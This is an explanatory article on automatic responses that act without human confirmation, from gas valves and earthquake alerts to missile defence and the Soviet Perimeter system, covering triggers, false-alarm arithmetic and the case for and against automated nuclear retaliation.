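# Automatic responses to fast-moving events without human confirmation: their dangers and how to bound them

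## What is a predelegated automatic response?

A predelegated automatic response is an action that a machine takes when a set condition is met, on authority that people gave in advance, without anyone confirming the particular case. Airbags, household circuit breakers, the guns on some warships that fire at incoming missiles, and the bank software that blocks a card after a strange purchase all work this way. The word "predelegation" comes from nuclear command.

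People mostly set up such responses because they expect to have no time to approve each one. For most natural hazards, scientists and emergency managers decide together what to tell the public. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) points out that they cannot do this for earthquakes, because the rupture grows and the shaking spreads before anybody could approve an alert. The US Geological Survey (USGS) therefore lets its warning system, ShakeAlert, set off machinery directly. USGS's *ShakeAlert®* lists examples such as slowing trains, opening fire-station doors before they can jam, and closing pipeline valves.

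For example, a factory might have a boiler room with a gas sensor near the ceiling, a small controller, and a motorised valve on the supply pipe. When the sensor reads above 20% of the concentration at which the gas could ignite, the controller shuts the valve.

### Four steps, and a decision taken early

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. For short, these can be called sense, classify, decide and act. In the boiler room, the sensor measures the air once a second (sense). The controller compares the reading with the 20% line and labels the result "leak" or "no leak" (classify). A rule ties the label "leak" to shutting the valve, though it could have been tied to a bell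 or a fan instead (decide). The motor then turns to shut the valve (act).

Each function can be fully manual, fully automatic or anything in between, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. If the factory automates only the first two steps and leaves the third to a night operator, it has an alarm, which becomes an automatic response once the third step also runs by itself.

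Autonomous weapons work the same way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), describes weapons whose sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon applies force when the measurements match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

Automating the third step moves the human decision to an earlier date. The engineer who typed "20%" into the controller was deciding what should happen on every future night when the reading crossed 20%. This is harder than deciding on the spot, because the rule covers cases that nobody has seen yet. An engineer in the room would notice an open tin of solvent under the sensor, but an engineer writing the rule has to anticipate it, along with a sensor that drifts with age and a January night when cutting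 the gas would freeze the pipes.

The ICRC draws the same conclusion for commanders. Because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know who or what will set it off, or exactly when and where, the commander has to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI, someone who reviews individual decisions asks whether each one was acceptable, whereas someone who sets limits in advance asks whether those limits allow too much.

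### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role during the event. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. In this case, the controller sounds an alarm, and the valve stays open until the night operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person supervising it stops it in time, so the valve shuts after a thirty-second countdown unless the operator cancels. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts before anyone can intervene, and the valve shuts within a second or two.

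The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator falls asleep. With the operator in the loop, the gas keeps flowing. With the operator on the loop, the valve shuts after thirty seconds. With the operator out of the loop, falling asleep makes no difference. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. They note that the well-known ten-level scale of automation hides the break between these two roles, because it places "executes if the human approves" and "executes unless the human vetoes" next to each other at levels five and six, as if the second were only slightly more automated than the first.

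Usage varies, sometimes in ways that matter. Baum and Laux count the engineer who can go back and adjust the 20% line as a person on the loop, in a mode they call anticipatory. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to correct, although someone can change its sensitivity beforehand. This usage has the advantage of recognizing the role of the person who wrote the rule, but it puts the same label on an operator with a cancel button and an engineer asleep at home. Only the operator can keep the valve open, so in the plainer sense the engineer is out of the loop.

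The phrase "human in the loop" also causes confusion because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential acts; and machine learning, where it is to supply feedback for further training. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, which runs from sensor to controller to motor and back, from the everyday sense of "in the loop", which means being kept informed. An operator who gets a text message after the valve has shut is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

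The operator's role also can't be determined from the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which describes an operator in the loop. The Pentagon defines autonomy by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how advanced the weapon is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

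### Triggers and their errors

The trigger is the condition, computed from inputs, that starts the response. In the boiler room, it is a reading above 20%. The trigger stands in for the event people care about, a dangerous leak, but does not always match it. A false alarm occurs when the trigger is met but the event is not happening, as when solvent fumes reach the sensor and the valve shuts although the room is safe. A miss occurs when the event is happening but the trigger is not met, as when gas pools in a corner that the sensor does not reach.

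Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 10%, the valve will catch more leaks but also shut more often when there is no leak. At 40%, it will rarely shut without a leak but will sometimes stay open through the start of a real one.

Better sensors reduce errors but do not eliminate them when the trigger depends on a forecast. Minson and colleagues imagined a perfect earthquake warning system that obtains the size and extent of each rupture the instant it begins. They tested it on ten million simulated Californian earthquakes, issuing an alert whenever the expected shaking exceeded the level at which the user would suffer damage. Real shaking varies around the expected value by about a factor of two, so the system still made errors. For a user who would suffer damage at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, 63% of the outcomes were misses, 25% were correct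 alerts, and about 12% were false alarms, excluding the many small tremors that correctly triggered no alert. Misses dominate because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so even the tiny fraction that shake much harder than expected produce many misses.

The confirmation window is the time available to check an alarm before it is too late to act on it. Suppose a leaking joint takes four minutes to raise the water in a boiler room from the level that triggers the alarm to a dangerous level, and the valve needs ten seconds to close. The operator then has three minutes and fifty seconds to walk over, look, and decide. If the pipe has snapped and the water reaches the dangerous level in twenty seconds, the window is ten seconds, which is too short for a human in the loop to check the alarm. The window depends on the event and on how fast the valve closes, so the same factory can have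 a long window for one kind of leak and none for another.

Delivery delays also shorten the warning time. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports that technical glitches delayed some government phone alerts by more than five seconds, in a system that may give only a few seconds of warning.

### Authority given to a person, authority given to a machine

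A leader can predelegate a response to people as well as to machines. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, under specified conditions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes those conditions. The instructions listed kinds of major attack, such as missiles launched at the United States from a submarine or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone empowered to act in the president's place. Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself and tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

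This resembles writing a trigger, except that when the condition comes true, a commander who holds such authority still looks at the case, may find it odd, and may decline to act. Eisenhower relied on that. He wanted Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders so that they would be of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. A controller carries out the instruction as written, so if the engineer meant "shut the valve when there is a leak" but wrote "shut the valve above 20%", the valve will also shut when solvent raises the reading above 20%.

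Some arrangements combine the two. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a Soviet system called Perimeter. Former officers' accounts of it differ, and some say it never entered service. Once switched on in a crisis, it would have looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and then checked for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between fifteen minutes and an hour, it would have passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. The transfer of authority would have been automatic, but a person would still have made the final decision. That person might not have been much of a check, being cut off in a bunker with a machine's report that war had begun.

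### Written rules and trained models

The rule in the boiler room fits on one line, and anybody can read it. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "first wave" AI for systems like this, in which people write if-then rules and a machine applies them. Airline autopilots and nuclear power plants have used such rules for decades. These systems work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, because the rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

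The factory could instead train a model. It would collect five years of readings from a dozen sensors, along with temperature and fan speed, and mark the hours in which there was a real leak. A learning program would then adjust a large set of numbers in the model until its output separated those hours from the rest. The finished model turns each new set of readings into a score between 0 and 1, and the controller shuts the valve when the score is above 0.9. An engineer chose that threshold, but nobody wrote down which patterns of readings would exceed it, and nobody can find out by reading the program.

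Such a model may well outperform the one-line rule. It could learn that solvent fumes rise and fade in a way that leaking gas does not. But people at the factory can no longer go through the rule beforehand and work out what it will do in each case, as predelegation requires. They have to test the model on examples instead, and rare events provide few or none. Horowitz and colleagues make this point about warning of a surprise nuclear attack, for which no real data exist. The ICRC is concerned about weapons that their users cannot understand or predict, especially where machine learning lets the weapon's functioning change after activation.

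Plain-language instructions to a language model fall between written rules and learned behavior. For example, a person may write the rule "Shut the valve if you think there is a leak", but training determines what the model treats as a leak.

Automatic responses do not need AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a mine's trigger can be as simple as a weight.

### What kind of action follows

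Three differences between automatic responses matter more than the technology inside them: whether anyone can reverse the action, whether it affects only the owner's system or also other people, and whether it only warns or uses force. Many responses fall between warning and force, such as closing a valve, which does more than warn but is not force in the military sense.

| Response | Reversible? | Whom it reaches | Warning or force |
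|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert on a phone | Largely; a correction can follow | The public | Warning only |
| Gas valve shuts | Yes, within minutes | The owner's factory | Physical action, no force |
| Train slows | Yes | The railway and its passengers | Physical action, no force |
| Ship's gun fires at an incoming object | No | Whoever is in or under the object | Force |
| Mine explodes | No | Whoever sets it off | Force |

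Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, belongs near the bottom of the table. A system's place in the table is not always fixed, because a warning it sends to people can also trigger an automatic action. According to USGS, one ShakeAlert message can prompt a person to take cover and trigger a machine to stop a train.

Designers of software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, already sort actions in a similar way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for such agents and found that 36% of them included a human approval step. These steps were concentrated on actions that were destructive, touched a live system, moved money or reached the outside world.

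A little arithmetic shows why one error rate can be fine for one response and ruinous for another. The review *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* gives a formula, taken from Minson and colleagues, for the share of losses that a warning system saves:

saving = (1 − (f + 1)/r) / (m + 1)

Here f is the number of false alarms for each correct one, m is the number of misses for each correct alarm, and r is how many times larger the damage is than the cost of acting. The saving is positive only if r is greater than f + 1. Suppose the boiler-room valve closes on nine false alarms for every real leak and misses no leaks. If each closure costs $200 in lost production and a fire would cost $1 million, r is 5,000 and the factory saves 99.8% of the loss. If the same trigger instead floods the room with foam that ruins $200,000 worth of machinery, ten floods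 cost $2 million to prevent one $1 million fire. Minson and colleagues therefore advise users whose protective action costs little to set the alert level well below the level that causes damage and accept many false alarms.

The formula assumes that acting does the same harm whether the alarm is true or false. That holds for a valve but not for a weapon. An interceptor that hits a real missile uses up only the interceptor, but one that hits an airliner kills everyone on board, none of whom had a say in setting the threshold. The shot cannot be undone, and a foreign state may retaliate. Raising the threshold makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed, which can be just as terrible. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried first about a false alarm of nuclear attack, while their Chinese counterparts worried more about failing to detect a strike meant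 to disarm them.

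## Why remove the human step at all?

People who favour predelegation usually give one of four reasons: there may be too little time for approval, too many events may arrive at once, the people who should approve may be dead or out of contact, or a threat may be easier to believe if nobody can call it off. Shortage of time is the most common reason and the one best supported by experience, while the argument about threats is made almost entirely in nuclear strategy.

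### Too little time

Many American F-16 fighters have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which constantly predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the jet has almost run out of room to pull up, the system takes the controls from the pilot, rolls the jet upright and climbs. In 2016 it did this over Arizona for a student who had passed out in a hard turn, while the instructor, in another jet, was radioing the student to recover. If the system had needed the student's approval, the jet would have crashed.

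The designers set the trigger as late as they could, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A late trigger is also more reliable, because a pilot who saw the ground coming would normally have pulled up by then, and one who has not is probably distracted, disoriented or unconscious. A pilot who disagrees can still override the system.

Nuclear reactors also shut down without waiting for anyone. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the reactor's power, pressure or temperature passes a set limit, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power cut also releases the rods, so an electrical fault tends to stop the reactor. The operators must still cool the fuel for days afterwards, but they have more time to decide how. A false alarm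 mostly costs the owner electricity sales. Horowitz and colleagues name nuclear plants and airliners as places where automation has improved safety and reliability.

Unlike a reactor's thermometer, a rocket warning system has to work against an enemy who may try to deceive it. Israel has automated its rocket warnings too. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds, with no person in the chain. They credit rules that Israel wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. It must also help that the system only warns. A false alarm sends people to a shelter unnecessarily and may make them slower to go next time, but it does not kill anyone on the other side of the border.

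Golden Dome has just as little time and almost none of these advantages. It would use force against an enemy who wants to fool its sensors, and its operators can't practise on thousands of real attacks. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, describing its planned command system on September 14, 2026. He said people could approve every action in peacetime, and the system could become steadily more automatic as an attack sped up. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but object that this leaves open who may switch the system from human approval to automatic action.

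The interceptors that the Pentagon wants to put in orbit would have the least time to act. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) describes the intended sequence. Satellites detect a launch and pass on the missile's path, and an interceptor already in orbit receives an order to fire at it. Many of these interceptors are meant to hit during the boost phase, while the missile's engines are still burning, because the missile is then far from its target and has not yet released decoys.

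As an invented but plausible example, suppose the missile's engines burn for 180 seconds. The satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out the path, and the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to get there. That leaves an officer 15 seconds to see the alert, understand it and approve the shot.

The officer's time to decide is limited partly by the physics of rockets and partly by how many interceptors the Pentagon chooses to buy. Providing more time would be expensive. To give the officer 45 seconds, an interceptor would have to arrive in 90 seconds instead of 120. At the same speed, it could travel only three-quarters as far and cover little more than half the area, so the constellation would need almost 1.8 times as many interceptors. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, whose analysis Scoles cites, estimated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average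 of two within reach of every point on Earth. On these timings, giving the officer an extra half-minute would raise that number to about 3,400.

Guetlein was describing an intention, and none of this is in service. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts of the interceptor system, and flight tests begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons. Nobody outside the programme can yet judge how well the automation works.

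Lowther and McGiffin (2019) apply the same reasoning to nuclear retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They trace how warning time has shrunk. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. In that time, the warning system has to detect the attack, the president has to choose a response, and the order has to reach the forces. They conclude that the existing system may soon be too slow.

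In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that most of the new weapons do not shorten the warning. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, which is launched on a missile and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile. Its exact target is harder to predict, but the president would have more time to move to safety or order a response. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens coasts, not the command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien is persuasive about the weapons he discusses, though a short-range hypersonic missile launched from close by would still leave very few minutes. Even six minutes is much longer than the seconds available to an orbital interceptor, so showing that a machine may have to fire the interceptor does not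 show that a machine may have to order the retaliation.

### Too many events at once

A person who has time to check one alarm may not have time to check a hundred. An attendee at an industry meeting on Golden Dome told Defense One (2025) that the programme faced a "quantity challenge" as well as a "time challenge", and that AI could sort through the threats much faster than a human.

Gopalaswamy and Dant explain why the problem grows faster than the number of missiles. In a large attack, several interceptors could reach each missile, and each interceptor can fire only once. Someone or something has to assign interceptors to missiles, decide which missiles to leave for defences further along, and separate real launches from decoys and debris. If an officer took five seconds to approve each shot, approving shots at a hundred missiles would take more than eight minutes, and the missiles' engines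 would have stopped long before then. Even a very fast officer would have trouble, because an interceptor sent after one missile is no longer available for its neighbour, so a shot that looks right by itself may be wrong for the defence as a whole. A person can sensibly approve only a plan for the whole attack, or a rule for making such plans.

Dan Wald of the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton described this arrangement to Defense One as moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. It would work only if the supervisor could follow the machine's actions quickly enough to stop it, which is doubtful if the whole exchange takes three minutes.

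The picture of hundreds of missiles also fits Golden Dome less well than it seems to. Scoles describes a report in which the Congressional Budget Office calculated that a space-based system would need about 7,800 interceptor satellites to handle ten intercontinental missiles launched nearly together. Such a system would not stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. The Arms Control Association reports that Guetlein's stated priority is also narrower, namely an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike meant to kill American leaders. An officer who spent five seconds on each of ten missiles would need 50 seconds, which exceeds the 15-second window in the example above, but mainly because the window is so short. For the attacks that Golden Dome might be able to stop, lack of time is a stronger reason for automation than the number of missiles.

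### When nobody acted

Leaving people in charge is also risky. Gopalaswamy and Dant give two examples of defences failing to respond. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis, in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. Base personnel detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody there had authority to act. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It had arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

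Both cases show the danger of inaction, but they are weaker evidence for removing the human step. The drone flights over Langley continued for seventeen nights, which was enough time to consult any official in the American government. Nobody had settled who could do what, and the base didn't know who was flying the drones. An automatic gun would have needed that information too, or else a rule to fire on any unidentified drone over a populated part of Virginia.

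The soldiers at Tower 22 did have little time, but the difficulty was telling two drones apart. A machine told to fire at anything approaching would have shot at both the attacking drone and the friendly one. If it had been told to hold fire while a friendly drone was due, it might have done exactly what the soldiers did. Better identification would have helped either a person or a machine. The Langley case supports predelegation in its broad sense, which means settling in advance who may act and on what grounds. A base can give that authority to an officer.

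### Lost communications

The person who should approve an action may be dead or unreachable, so the designer has to choose what the machine does when it receives no signal. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) compare two such designs in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Early electric trams had a "dead man" switch that stopped the tram if the driver was incapacitated. Early B-52 bombers had a switch that would detonate the nuclear bomb if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

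A stopped tram does little harm, so stopping is a safe default. Nuclear retaliation has no safe default. If the system does nothing when no orders arrive, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders and cutting their cables, which gives the enemy a reason to try. If it launches instead, a communications failure could help to start a war.

The United States dealt with this partly by giving authority to people, as Eisenhower had done in 1957. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union gave much of the same job to the Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand.

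Blair learned how the chain from activation to launch worked from Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. The General Staff sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. It contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Instruments looked for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If they found both, the station sent a launch order through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
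4. Those rockets flew over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order.
5. The nuclear missiles below launched without any action by their local crews.

The Soviets tried out the chain on November 13, 1984. A rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which came 40 minutes apart and seemed unremarkable.

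Sources disagree about how many officers were in the bunker and whether they could decline to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions a single man with a launch button. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, reports that in the early 1980s the Soviets at least considered a version in which a computer alone would give the order.

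One defence of Perimeter is that it gave people more time. If radar showed American missiles on the way, a Soviet leader without Perimeter would have to launch within minutes or risk losing the ability to launch at all, even though the radar might be wrong. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because the system would not fire if nothing exploded, and retaliation would still follow if the attack was real. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces an extract in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians familiar with the system, give this explanation to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Zheleznyakov said the point was to cool down "hotheads".

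This is a good argument, but it depends on the trigger. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and silence from Moscow, which are much harder to produce by mistake than a false radar track. But a single explosion during a crisis, perhaps an accident with a Soviet weapon, might have coincided with a communications failure. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when leaders would have switched the system on.

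Perimeter may still be running. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was in place on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Lowther and McGiffin noted in 2019 that a former commander of Russia's missile forces had since described it as improved and functioning.

### The call for an American equivalent

Lowther and McGiffin compared automation with three alternatives in 2019 and did not present it as an attractive choice. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike and respond, which meant accepting many American deaths. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could station its own fast weapons close to its rivals, hoping to frighten them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin warned that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose.

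Their 2024 proposal is more specific. Soon after an election, the president would review a set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process the warning data and show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest match and authorise the response itself. At each stage, several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same result; otherwise, a person would step in.

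The meeting is the strongest part of this plan. Under current procedures, a president may have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose among options, and Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them. A decision made over several calm days could well be better than one made on the way to a bunker. But manual mode has that benefit too. Automatic mode would save a few more minutes and allow a response if the president is dead, but nobody would check whether the attack on the screen is real or resembles anything the president had in mind. Another drawback is that the requirement for agreement would return ambiguous cases to a person after the algorithms had used up some of the time.

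Despite the shared nickname, the proposal also differs from Perimeter in its trigger. Perimeter was designed to respond only after explosions, while the American system would respond to incoming weapons before any had landed. It would therefore rely on the kind of warning that Perimeter allowed a leader to distrust. Lowther and McGiffin called their idea "far more than" an automated dead man's switch because the system would assess the attack and determine the response.

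O'Brien doubts that the data would be good enough. A nuclear attack would probably follow a conventional war in which the enemy attacks satellites, radars and communications and feeds false information to those that survive. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien answers that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. A system that treated missing data as a sign of attack would be dangerous, and one that ignored missing data might fail to respond in the situation it was built for.

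He prefers to protect the people who decide. The United States could have more mobile command posts and backup communications, and restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that the president could stay in the air longer. It could also give submarine captains sealed letters telling them what to do if the government is gone. These measures would make it less important to decide within six minutes, though no easier, because the forces and some legitimate authority would still exist after an attack.

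### Making a threat believable

The commitment argument is for removing a person who might decide not to carry out the threat, whereas the earlier arguments were for making up for one who is absent or too slow. A related motive can be domestic. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them.

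Suppose one nuclear power threatens to launch if another crosses some line. If the second country can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so its leaders may conclude that the first country is bluffing. The economist Thomas Schelling described a way to make such threats more credible, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatening country takes steps that make war more likely whether or not it would choose war at the time. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

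*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that an automatic launch system comes closest to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A leader who has made a public threat or put missiles on high alert still has to order the launch. A computer would launch even if launching had become pointless, unless programmed otherwise. People would still have to build the system, switch it on and leave it on, so the commitment is never quite complete.

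The commitment also works only if the other side knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviets have not yet announced it. Perimeter had a similar weakness. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about it, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News. Since the Soviet Union did not advertise Perimeter, the system makes more sense as insurance against losing the leadership than as a threat. Lowther and McGiffin meant the American system to be public. They imagine a president in a crisis switching to automatic mode and telling the adversary.

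### What the experiments found

No country is known to have used an automatic launch system to win a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

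In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automatic version they also confirm that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

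The first two studies used members of the British public, each of whom saw one version. The second study removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. The third used members of parliament (MPs). Only 117 MPs took part, so Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both versions, in random order, which gives a small sample more statistical power.

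| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing Putin's line | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
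| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference; about 39% in both cases | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The public generally believed the automatic threat more, but it did not always make them back down. In the first study, between 42% and 47% still favoured crossing the line. The MPs thought the automatic threat no more likely to end in a nuclear attack, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automatic system, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would accept a retreat more easily if they could point to something as unprecedented as a machine with launch authority.

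Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening and to increase support for military spending, a reaction that would be one of the drawbacks of using the threat. Neither happened to a significant degree. Concern about Russia was already so high in both versions that it had little room to rise.

These results make the commitment argument more plausible than it was as pure theory, but they don't settle it. The finding about MPs comes from a small sample, and each MP could see exactly what differed between the two versions. Participants also received confirmation that the system existed and was on, which a real government would rarely have. A real cabinet would have to wonder whether Putin was lying about the machine, so the problem of bluffing would remain. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), states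 without qualification that automation made the threats more credible. That is true of the public samples but not of the MPs, whose views probably matter more in a crisis.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

The main objection to the commitment argument is that the lack of human intervention that makes the threat credible also prevents anyone from stopping a response to a false alarm. Dr. Strangelove praises the doomsday machine for its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". But in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on.

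Whether an automatic threat is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that an ordinary threat leaves a 4% chance that the adversary crosses the line, and that the leader would then carry it out half the time, so the chance of nuclear war is 2%. An automatic threat is more frightening, so the chance of crossing falls to 1%, but war now always follows. The total risk is then 1% plus the chance that the machine fires on a false alarm. Leaving aside the leader's own mistakes, the machine makes war less likely only if the chance of a false launch during the crisis is below 1%. In the Estonian scenario, deploying strike aircraft is part of the trigger, and NATO would surely be flying many aircraft near a war on its own border.

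The country making the threat may not want to reduce that risk too visibly. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident can push the other side to back down, so a machine known to be reliable might be less frightening. They oppose building such systems but warn that a government might be tempted to. That government could try to protect itself with a secret way to cancel the launch, but if its adversary suspected this, the threat would again depend on whether a human was prepared to start a nuclear war.

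## When is acting at once better than waiting?

A machine should act at once when its alarm is probably real, when delay would do serious harm, or when acting on a false alarm would do little harm. A short calculation can weigh these factors against each other, starting with the base rate (how often the real event occurs). When events are rare, even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms.

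### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Suppose an event happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A detector catches 99.9% of these events and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. Over ten million days, it would sound on 999 of the 1,000 event days and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 quiet days. Only about 9% of its 10,998 alarms would be real.

The 99.9% is the chance that the system raises an alarm when an event happens, but a person who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an event is happening. Most people expect that second figure to be much higher than it is, because they hear that a system is accurate and assume that a positive result is probably right. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper about finding damage in structures from photographs, describes this mistake as the base rate fallacy.

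It also matters whether the false alarm rate is per day or per test. A detector with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day gives one every two or three years, but a detector that makes a fresh test every second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each test, gives 86 a day.

In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining methods popular at the time failed because none could get below about one false alarm per thousand events, the same rate as in the example. On a network that records a million events a day, that would be 1,000 false alarms daily. Erbacher thinks the field still underestimates how low the rate has to be.

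### A second sensor

One remedy is to add a second sensor and act only when both sound. If the second sensor is as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, it confirms 998 of the 999 real alarms but only 10 of the 9,999 false ones. The event is real in 998 of the 1,008 cases where both sound, or 99%.

Now suppose that the second sensor also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same kind of sunlight sets off both flame sensors. This produces about 1,000 joint false alarms, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to 998 out of 1,998, or about 50%. A joint false alarm happens about once in 10,000 days, as often as the event itself.

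This is a common-cause error. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help, because sunlight that set off the first two would set it off too. A less accurate sensor that works differently might help a great deal. If the second sensor caught only 95% of events and gave false alarms on 1% of quiet days, but its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 90% of joint alarms would be real. Requiring both alarms would mean missing one event in twenty.

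It's hard to find out how often two sensors share their errors. Each sensor in the example gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 days, so collecting 100 false alarms from one sensor would take about 274 years. The owner could run the pair for decades without seeing a joint false alarm and wrongly conclude that the sensors were independent.

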